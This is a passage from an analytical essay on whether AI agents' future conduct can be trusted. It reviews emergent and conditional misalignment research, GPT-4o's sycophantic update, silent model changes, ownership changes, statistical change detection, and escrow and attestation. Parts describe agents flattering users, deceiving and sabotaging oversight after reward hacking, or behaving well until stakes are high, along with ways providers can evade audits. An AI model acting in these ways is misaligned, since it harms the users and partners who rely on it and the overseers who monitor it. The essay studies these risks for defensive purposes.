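In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. Training on wrong answers in any area made the model broadly harmful, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another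 OpenAI model, o3-mini.

Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made misaligned copies behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a similar pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and that adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

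These findings make it harder to tell a type change from the exposure of something hidden, because the harmful character was in the model before the fine-tuning. The Nazi party in 1928 is a somewhat similar case, since it already existed but had 2.6 per cent of the vote. I would still call the model's change a type change, because it would have answered the same questions harmlessly before the fine-tuning.

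It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning does this. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with publicly downloadable weights on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). A model whose rate of bad behaviour rose from 10 to 55 per cent would score 0.5, because it moved half the distance from 10 to 100.

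The average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral-3-14B's score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also became worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the training method left much of its unusual design untouched. Deception increased in every model, though only negligibly in Qwen3.8-27B. But on eight of Betley's original questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset and used AI judges to score the results.

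The datasets in these experiments were also deliberately bad. When Wang and colleagues rewarded models for cheating on real programming tasks, they saw more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad malice. The risk from fine-tuning depends heavily on the model and the data, so someone who knows only that a principal has fine-tuned its agent can't tell much about that risk.

### An update that went wrong

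On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to replace the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores it used in reinforcement learning, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that kept flattery in check.

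Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, completing the rollout on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

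The new version of GPT-4o put pleasing users ahead of helping them more often than the old one had, so this was a type change, though a fairly mild and unintended one. Jervis worried that leaders cannot bind their successors, but OpenAI could not even predict its own model's behaviour a week ahead. If a customer had asked on 23 April how the model would behave the following week, OpenAI would probably have given an honest but wrong answer.

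### New versions under an old name

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May, all under the same name. Earlier models had changed in this way too. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study of such drift by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it. These were changes in ability, but GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which is closer to a change in aims.

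Later studies looked more directly at conduct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who held long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. They used the same model name both times, but OpenAI can assign that name to a new version. By the second occasion, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

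The direction of change is hard to predict. In *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to users' delusions, the rate of such behaviour rose from 32 per cent in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 per cent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16 per cent in GPT-5.4. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in games rose across generations of some companies' models and fell across generations of others'. Some of the cooperation rates came from as few as 56 trials, but they are a reason not to assume that a new version will bargain like the old one.

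Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how often models change. They sent hourly queries to 189 online access points for models, run by ten providers, for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per access point per year. All but three involved models with downloadable weights, which customers might have expected to be especially stable. They found no changes in the models that OpenAI served itself, but one in a version of GPT-4o served through Microsoft's Azure. They could not tell what had caused the changes. New hardware or software could explain some of them, so models' aims probably change much less often.

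### New instructions, tools and memories

A principal can also change an agent by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before each conversation. The edit takes effect at once and requires no training. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four models produced strategies for a cooperation game after instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other less than 1 per cent of the time, while its cooperative strategies always did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated 41 per cent of the time, so the effect of such instructions varies between models.

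Chauvin and colleagues report that on three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered instructions. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. By contrast, a junior official who rewrote a state's foreign policy overnight would have trouble getting anyone to carry it out.

An agent's memory can change its behaviour without any decision by its principal, because the agent collects text as it works. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether such text can cause emergent misalignment with no change to the weights. Models read identical harmful answers about finance or sport, presented either as examples of how to respond or as evidence about someone else. The rate of broadly misaligned behaviour was about 30 percentage points higher when the answers were presented as examples. An agent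 that reads other people's documents could therefore pick up bad conduct from them, perhaps because someone planted it there. The effect should end if the software deletes the text, but it may persist if the software saves the text as a memory.

New tools mainly change what an agent can do. A dishonest purchasing agent becomes more dangerous when it gains access to a bank account, as a hostile state does when it acquires a navy. Its type need not have changed. Other parts of the software can also affect how an agent behaves. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found dramatic differences in behaviour when testers reached the same OpenAI model through the chat website and through the interface for programmers. OpenAI's software redirects some sensitive conversations to other models, so a person who returns to the same chatbot may be talking to a different model.

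### A new principal

When a firm gets a new owner, that owner can keep the firm's AI agents as they are, give them new instructions or replace their models. Even an unaltered agent now acts for someone else. A negotiating agent that faithfully served a friendly firm will pursue very different goals if it serves a hostile owner just as faithfully.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2026, though as a supplier. Cursor is an AI coding tool that offers OpenAI's models to programmers. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and it completed the purchase in August, as reporters Shah and Kalia wrote that month. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

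In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI says it made the decision because it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms of service, given that Elon Musk's companies have violated contracts before. OpenAI says that Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI adds that its upcoming model, Astra, gives it a greater responsibility to make sure customers follow the terms.

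OpenAI praised the Cursor team, with whom it had worked for nearly four years, and did not accuse Cursor of anything. But Cursor's good record counted for less than its new owner's bad one. This fits the finding of Renshon and colleagues that observers discount a country's record when a powerful new leader takes over. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, so the companies had planned for the possibility as states rarely can.

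OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. SpaceX bought Cursor to get a coding agent that could compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and was already training a model jointly with Cursor. OpenAI's statement does not mention competition. The joint training also means that the sale may soon leave programmers who stay with Cursor using a different model, with different weights, under the same name.

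Theft would be harder for others to notice. A thief who copied an agent's weights could fine-tune the copy and send it to deal with people who trusted the original, while the original kept working as before. A government or court might also order a developer to hand over an agent or change its instructions, perhaps in secret. In both cases the agent's long record of fair dealing would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of what the new principal wanted.

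### The same agent in a new situation

An agent's conduct can also change sharply without a change of type, when it meets circumstances in which it would always have behaved differently. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, built models that behave this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80 per cent of them normal and 20 per cent for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

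In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary helpful conversations with insecure code, which made up 20 per cent of the data. GPT-4o's answers to standard test questions were misaligned less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was instructed to format its answers like computer code.

The training changed these models' types, but their types stayed the same between the road trip and the fishing trip. Someone who had used the fish model to plan car journeys for a year would have an excellent record to rely on. If the conversation then turned to boats, they would probably think someone had altered the model that day. In Haynes's account of Germany in 1897, the country's aims likewise had not changed.

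A buyer whose agent has been honest in a thousand small purchases should therefore be careful about relying on it for a very large one, even if nobody has updated the agent. The evidence of its honesty is still current but comes from a different kind of situation.

### How AI agents compare with states

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list difficulties with commitment and trust among the things that can stop AI agents from cooperating. They also observe that AI systems differ from people and companies in ways that lead to different risks and solutions. Applying the theorists' arguments about states' future intentions to AI agents is an inference, and states and AI agents differ in several ways that affect it.

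AI agents can change much faster than states. Germany's turn to Nazism took years, while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in two days. Changing an agent also takes far fewer people. Changing a state's aims usually requires winning an election, staging a coup or persuading a cabinet, but training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples was enough to make it broadly harmful.

The changes are also less visible. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Five documented a model name that always refers to one fixed version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024, though it recorded at least some of the changes in a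 public log. Customers can test a model for changes themselves, with mixed success.

Changes to an AI agent are much easier to reverse than changes to a state. A developer that keeps a copy of the old weights can restore the old model exactly, as OpenAI did, but nobody in 1933 could restore the Germany of 1928. Retraining can also repair a harmful model. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent.

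Further training can appear to repair a model without fully doing so. Dubiński and colleagues trained similarly damaged models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code. Restoring saved weights avoids this problem if the saved version was sound, but it doesn't fix copies that other people have already downloaded or stolen.

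In the two-type model, a high chance of repair can keep an agent harmless most of the time, even though evidence about its present type goes out of date quickly. Suppose an agent receives five updates a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of making a harmless agent harmful and a 50 per cent chance of repairing a harmful one. These rates are invented. Knowledge of the agent's present type would then lose half its value in about ten weeks, compared with 13.5 years for the rival state in the earlier example. But in the long run the agent would be harmless about 98 per cent of the time, and the state only 40 per cent.

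The agent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of turning harmful at least once in a year, which is too high if a single betrayal could be ruinous. The 50 per cent repair rate also assumes that the agent's principal wants to fix it. OpenAI hurried to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that it had never wanted, but a principal that had deliberately told its agent to cheat would be in no hurry. If each update had only a 2 per cent chance of repairing a harmful agent, the long-run chance that the agent is friendly would fall from 98 to 67 per cent. The principal's future intentions usually matter most, and even a perfect reading of the agent's weights would not reveal them.

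AI agents can also change together. In the two-type model, each friendly state had a 3 per cent chance of turning hostile each year, so a government with many friends could expect to keep most of them the next year. A hundred AI agents may belong to a hundred different firms, but if they all run on the same AI model, one bad update could change them all at once. Someone who relies on many agents would be safer if those agents ran on models from several developers.

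## Whether others can detect that an AI agent has changed

A possible change in an AI agent is less worrying if others can notice it quickly. If a firm discovers within ten small deals that a supplier's agent has started to cheat, it loses a little money and stops dealing with the agent. To detect a change, outsiders can track the agent's behavior or test whether it still runs on the same model. Both methods often work, but they do badly against an agent that behaves normally until it has a lot to gain.

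### Keeping score of an agent's conduct

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. One of the main tools is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page devised in the 1950s. To use it, an observer must estimate how the agent behaves before and after a change, but doesn't need to estimate the switching rate, as belief updating in the two-type model requires.

Suppose an agent cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds before a change and 60 per cent after it. A changed agent is then 8 times as likely to defect in any round as an unchanged one (40 per cent against 5), and 0.63 times as likely to cooperate (60 per cent against 95). After each round, the watcher adds the natural logarithm of the ratio for the agent's move to a running score, so a defection adds 2.08 and cooperation subtracts 0.46. The watcher never lets the score fall below zero, so a long record of cooperation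 before the change can't delay the alarm. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 100, or about 4.61.

Any three defections within six rounds are enough to set off the alarm. For example, if the agent defects in rounds 1, 3 and 5 and cooperates in rounds 2 and 4, the score goes from 0 to 2.08, 1.62, 3.70, 3.24 and 5.32, and the alarm sounds in the fifth round.

After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 2.08 − 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.56 a round, so it should reach the threshold of ln 100, or about 4.61, in roughly eight rounds. An exact calculation, which allows for the floor at zero and for jumps past the threshold, gives 8.7 rounds. Before the change, the score tends to fall, so only an unlucky run of defections can set off the alarm. This threshold guarantees an average of at least 100 rounds between false alarms, and in this example the average is about 860.

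A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but also delays the detection of a real change. Raising it to ln 1,000 makes the guarantee against false alarms ten times stronger and adds about four rounds to the delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports a proof by Gary Lorden that, as false alarms become very rare, essentially no other method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay.

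The delay in detecting a change is measured in rounds, which can be very short. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out that a delay of 60 observations lasts two months at one observation a day, but one second at 60 a second. An agent that makes hundreds of deals a day gives its partners evidence far faster than a state whose goodwill is seriously tested every few years.

The watcher also has to guess how a changed agent will behave. *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (2016) studies the case where that guess is wrong. The table shows how the same alarm performs if the agent changes less than the watcher expected.

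| Rounds in which the agent cooperates | Average rounds until the alarm | Extra defections by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 18 | 3.6 |
| 85% | 50 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 130 | 6.6 |
| 95% (no change) | 860 | 0 |

The last column counts defections beyond the 5 per cent that the unchanged agent would have committed anyway. An agent that cheats only slightly more than before commits more of these extra defections in total than one that cheats much more, because it takes so much longer to catch. Even in the best case, the agent's partners suffer several defections before the alarm. That is tolerable if each defection means a late delivery, but not if a single one could bankrupt them.

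The method fails completely if the changed agent keeps cooperating in 95 per cent of rounds until the stakes are high. Until then, the score rises only occasionally, by chance, as before. When the agent finally cheats on a large deal, the score goes up by 2.08, less than half of what is needed to trigger the alarm. The alarm would probably not go off even after the betrayal, though a warning would be of little use by then.

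The patient expansionist behaves this way as a strategy, but an agent can do so without a plan, as the fish-recipe model of Dubiński and colleagues showed.

### Playing against opponents that switch strategy

A player that notices a change also has to decide how to respond. Researchers in multi-agent learning, which studies programs that learn by interacting with one another, have worked on this problem for decades, because a strategy that beats an opponent now may fail once that opponent changes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal et al., 2017) sorts the algorithms by how they handle such changes. The simplest ignore the possibility of change. Others gradually forget old evidence, prepare responses to particular kinds of opponent, or learn a model of the opponent as they play. The most sophisticated also model what the opponent believes about them.

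Bayesian policy reuse, a method from the same period, gives an agent a library of strategies prepared in advance and a record of how well each does against each known type of opponent. The agent uses its recent results to judge which type it now faces, then plays the strategy that works best against that type. If a cooperative opponent turns hostile, the agent only has to recognise the hostile type, which is much faster than learning from scratch how to respond. The library is less helpful if the opponent starts doing something new.

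Language models can adapt to an opponent's change of strategy without special algorithms, because their prompt contains the history of the game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that changed strategy halfway through. The best model recovered in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for people.

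This is weak evidence that models adapt faster. Only ten people took part, and Singh and colleagues say in their introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people did. The average payoffs also look wrong. With the rewards they describe, a player who cooperates 67 per cent of the time can earn at most about 3.7 a round, but they report 4.01 for the model. Their results support only the conclusion that language models can respond to an obvious switch within a few rounds.

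An agent can also be too quick to respond to an apparent change. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents whose opponents also kept changing. Its method lets an agent revise its strategy only when its payoffs support the revision. In both test environments, these agents made far fewer revisions than agents using an older method and ended up closer to equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A player that treats every bad round as a betrayal will raise false alarms, like a watcher whose threshold is too low, and may provoke a partner that has not changed.

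All of these methods learn from what the opponent does, so they can't help until it does something different.

### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Small changes in an agent's behavior may reveal that it has a new model before that model does any harm. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive answers. Most research on testing these services concerns companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise, but the same tests could reveal that an agent's principal has replaced or retrained its model.

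Comparing individual answers doesn't work, because even the same model gives different answers on different hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, turned off random sampling, sent 100 queries to various services and to their own copies of the same models, and found that the answers never matched exactly.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared collections of answers from two models. They sent each model 25 prompts, collected about ten answers to each prompt, and counted how often two answers had the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. If answers from the same model match each other clearly more often than they match the other model's answers, the two models probably differ.

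At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case. It was much less likely to detect a copy that differed only by a small loss of numerical precision. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore be able to detect that an agent has changed without guessing what its principal has trained it to do.

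In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. The outputs of eleven services differed from those of the versions Meta had released, some by as much as if the service had substituted a different model.

A provider that expects a test can make it much less effective. Cai and colleagues found that when a provider used a compressed model for only 20 per cent of answers, the equality test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

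*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to avoid this by sending ordinary-looking prompts, asking for one answer to each, and checking how that answer ranks among answers from a genuine copy of the model. The test's developers had not tried it against an opponent who knew exactly how it worked. The tester must also run the genuine copy, which is impossible for models whose weights are secret.

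*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these tests, which also requires a genuine copy. The test uses the copy to measure how surprising each of the service's answers is, then counts those that remain very surprising after an adjustment for differences in settings. When a provider replaced 10 per cent of answers, the test, using 200 requests, detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged honest services in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. The researchers, who were promoting their own method, also ran adapted versions of the two older tests, which caught nothing once adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences in settings.

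The test was worst at detecting the previous release of the advertised model. In one setting it almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This suggests that updates can be hard to notice, since successive versions of a model are often very similar.

Someone who only wants to know whether a service has changed can compare its current answers with its past ones, without needing a genuine copy of the model. Earlier work by Chauvin and colleagues showed that a test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of previous methods. But the test uses log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word was, which many services don't reveal.

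Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved something similar using only text. They look for prompts where two words are almost exactly tied as the model's most likely first word. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so the model starts giving the same word every time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test could tell changed copies of nine small models from unchanged ones fairly well. After a single step of fine-tuning, it rated a changed copy as more suspicious than an unchanged one 87 per cent of the time. Hourly checks would cost about two dollars a year.

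They then watched 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public log directly confirmed one of them: Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The overall rate was about 2.4 changes per service per year, almost three times the rate in their earlier study. However, the sample was small, and they don't know what caused most of the changes.

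An agent's trading partners will often have less access than these researchers did. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users typically see only a fixed interface, can't control prompts or sampling, and have to check afterwards. A supplier negotiating with a customer's agent can't easily ask it to complete 25 Wikipedia passages, and the agent may refuse.

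Even with full access, a tester could miss a change that appears only when the stakes are high. Suppose a principal uses a different model only for the most valuable deal in every thousand. If a tester drew 200 of the agent's deals at random, there would be an 82 per cent chance that the other model had handled none of them. A tester who sent only small requests would never encounter it.

### Whether a detected change is harmful

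An auditor who finds that a model has changed still knows little about whether it has become dangerous. The services that Gao and colleagues flagged may simply have compressed a model to save money. They found that the difference between two services' answers explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far apart the services scored on a programming test. In the trials of *API-TAIL*, one service that openly added its own instructions to every conversation failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones, but those instructions might have told the model either to deceive people or merely to be polite.

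*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tests for a particular kind of harm by scoring each answer for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The tester decides how large a change to tolerate. The test works like a series of bets in which a bettor tries to tell the old model's scores from the new one's. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and can't expect to make a profit unless the scores differ by more than the tolerance. The test declares a change if the money reaches 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent.

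Richter and colleagues fine-tuned models to remove their safety training. For one model, the test detected almost 80 per cent of even the mildest cases, using up to 2,000 answers. The researchers also fine-tuned that model on harmless tasks. One copy, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, became more toxic than a copy deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all the fine-tuned copies when its tolerance was set low but passed them when it was set high. In another trial, it almost always detected when a much better translator replaced the model, because it checks for any change in the scores, including an improvement.

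This approach requires a reliable way to score the behaviour. Software can score toxic language fairly well, but Richter and colleagues say measuring deception is still an open problem. They also did not design the test to find bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so it wouldn't reliably catch the agent that waits for a large deal.

If harmful changes are rare, most alarms from a sensitive test will be about harmless changes. In the earlier example, an agent received five updates a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of making it harmful. A test that detected every update would raise five alarms a year, and 99 in 100 of them would be about harmless updates. Abandoning the agent after every alarm would be wasteful, so its partners would do better to return to small deals for a while and watch how the new version behaves. This protects them against an agent that has started to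 cheat often, but not against one that waits to cheat until they trust it again.

Even a perfect test of an agent's weights would not detect a change of owner. The new owner can also leave the agent's instructions unchanged until a deal is worth cheating on.

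## Whether AI agents and their principals can give assurance about future conduct

Tests and records of conduct can only reveal a change in an agent after it has happened. A trading partner would be safer if the agent's principal could show, when making a deal, that the agent would behave the same way until the deal was complete. Governments can't do this for their successors, and people disagree about whether AI agents and their principals can do better.

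Some properties of software could make an AI agent's future conduct easier to assure than a government's. A developer can store an exact copy of an agent and run it unchanged a year later. Others can, in principle, read its code or run it on thousands of test cases before they deal with it. Hammond and colleagues point out that a human negotiator can't forget a rival's secrets on request, but a developer could build an AI system that reliably erases them. In theory, agents that can read each other's code can also reach deals that mistrust would otherwise prevent, though Hammond and colleagues note that this has yet to find practical uses.

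On the doubtful view, an agent's good character gives little assurance if its principal can run a different agent tomorrow. Hammond and colleagues themselves expect people to place little trust in agents by default, partly because deployers can easily create and destroy them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider modifying an agent's weights to commit it to a certain action, but point out that the user could shut the agent down. The commitment problem that Powell described would then still exist, but for the principal rather than the agent.

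Both views are partly right, because some devices give assurance about the agent and others put the principal's money at risk.

### What each device can prove

| Device | What it proves | How long the proof lasts | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The provider has promised to serve one fixed version | Until the provider retires it or the principal chooses another | The provider and the principal |
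| Hash of the weights | A file of weights is identical to an earlier one | Until the next change to the file | Whoever checks the file and whoever runs the model |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip has loaded a particular program | Until the program next restarts or changes | The chip's maker and whoever has the machine |
| Agent identifier | This is the registered agent, and a known person or firm may answer for it | Until someone steals the identifier or its details go out of date | The issuer |
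| Escrow or smart contract | Money is available if one side breaks the deal | As long as the deposit stays in place | The holder of the money, or the code, and whoever reports a breach |
| Durable safeguards | Known kinds of fine-tuning do not remove a behaviour | Until someone finds a better method | Whoever tested them |

Version pinning means choosing one of the fixed versions of a model that some providers offer. It protects a customer from surprise updates but gives the customer's trading partners much less assurance, because the customer can switch versions in seconds. The agent's instructions, tools and memory can also still change, and even a fixed version may give different answers on different hardware.

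A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one weight out of billions gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A principal could therefore publish its agent's hash when it signed a deal, without revealing the weights, and an inspector could check the file six months later. Anyone can already do this for models with downloadable weights. But a match proves only that the old file still exists. The principal could keep that file for the inspector while running a different model. Hammond and colleagues also worry about this kind of false claim. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but for a large model, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

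Hardware attestation deals with this problem by making the machine report what it is running:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key inside each chip.
2. When the machine loads the agent, it calculates hashes of the software and the weights.
3. The trading partner sends the machine a random number.
4. The chip uses its key to sign the number together with the hashes.
5. The partner checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the agreement.

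The random number prevents the principal from sending an old report. Nvidia has offered attestation on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, and Apple's phones use attestation to check the company's AI servers before sending them any data. Both companies mainly wanted to keep customers' data private. To reassure a trading partner, the hashes would also have to cover the agent's instructions and tools.

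In 2025, researchers with physical access to Intel server processors used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract signing keys, which let them forge attestations. This is a serious weakness when a principal runs an agent on its own servers, because the principal has the same access. Attestation is more convincing if the agent runs on a neutral cloud company's machines.

Even a perfect attestation proves only that the agent has not changed, and an unchanged agent may still cheat when it first gets a large enough opportunity. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

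An agent identifier works more like a company registration number. Chan and colleagues would give one to each agent instance, meaning a running copy with its own memory, tools and history. The identifier could carry certificates, such as one stating how much the agent may do without human approval. It could also link the agent to a legally responsible person or firm, perhaps through an intermediary that reveals the name only in a dispute. That link would make it harder for a principal to cheat through one agent, delete it and return with a new one. An identifier could also record a change of owner, which hashes and attestations don't reveal.

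Identifiers give less assurance about future conduct. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's behaviour could become outdated as it continues to operate. Certificates are also only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others. When they wrote in 2025, agents had no way to authenticate one another comparable to the logins people use for online services.

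With escrow, the parties deposit money with someone who pays it out under agreed rules. A program on a blockchain, called a smart contract, can do this job, and both agents can read the program in advance. Smart contracts have existed for about a decade, and Chan and colleagues think agents can use them just as people do. The main limitation is that many agreements concern things a program can't observe, such as the condition of a building. Someone has to report those facts, and both sides have to trust the report.

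Escrow can protect a trading partner even if the agent's type changes. In the cooperation game from earlier sections, a deposit covering 16 of a possible loss of 20 would lower the trust a player needs from about 95 to 80 per cent. Escrow is less practical when a betrayal could ruin the victim, because a large enough deposit might be worth more than the deal.

Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which reverse what an agent has done. Two principals might let their agents trade only if a neutral monitor could cancel the transaction when one agent tricked the other into ignoring its rules. However, a rollback cannot reverse a physical injury, and easy rollbacks could lead principals to supervise their agents less carefully.

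Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would matter most if someone stole an agent's weights or its principal gave copies away. Ordinary safety training does not survive fine-tuning well. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that safeguards built with their method withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues soon found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat them. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success in 2025 by removing text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. Honesty would be much harder to protect this way, since a developer can hardly remove every example of people lying. A principal can also avoid all these safeguards by using a different model.

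### A year-long agreement with an update in month three

Suppose two bakery chains each use an AI agent to buy flour. The agents agree to buy all their flour through a joint order for a year, and a mill gives them a discount that saves each firm $10,000 a month. In any month, either firm could gain an extra $15,000 by secretly buying elsewhere, but doing so would cost the other firm $20,000. The mill's invoice would reveal the secret purchase at the end of the month, and the other firm would leave the agreement.

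At first, the second firm's agent keeps its agreements even when breaking them would save money. In March, the firm updates it to a version that only minimises costs. Cheating would gain the new version $15,000 but lose it savings of $10,000 for each remaining month of the year. That loss would be $90,000 in March and still $20,000 in October, so it keeps the agreement. In November only December's $10,000 is left to lose, so it cheats, eight months after the update. Until then, its orders look the same as the old version's.

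Version pinning doesn't help the first firm, because the second firm chose the update. Attestation before each order would reveal the update by April, but not whether it fixed a security flaw or gave the agent new aims. An identifier would stop the second firm from denying that the agent was its own.

Now suppose each firm has also put $20,000 in escrow. Cheating would gain the second firm $15,000 but cost it $30,000 in November or $20,000 in December. The new version therefore keeps the agreement all year, even though it cares only about money. If the update was faulty and the agent cheats anyway, the first firm receives the deposit, which covers its loss. The deposit also covers the first firm's loss if the second firm shuts its agent down and stops ordering, even though the shutdown would erase a promise that existed only in the agent's weights.

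But the deposit has to be large enough. If the mill's invoice had only a 60 per cent chance of exposing a secret purchase, the deposit would have to be more than $25,000 to prevent cheating in December. If flour prices fell sharply and cheating became worth $40,000, the deposit would have to be even larger.

The firms would probably do best to combine several measures. The agreement could require attestation before each order and two weeks' notice of any update, and let either side leave without penalty after an update. It would then work more like a series of short agreements, each lasting until the next update, and the mill might offer a smaller discount because it could no longer count on a full year of orders.

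### How far a principal's promises bind

No deposit or attestation will cover everything a principal might do, so others also have to decide how far to trust its promises. A safety promise by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented case. In September 2023, the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards that each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, it issued a third version of the policy without that promise.

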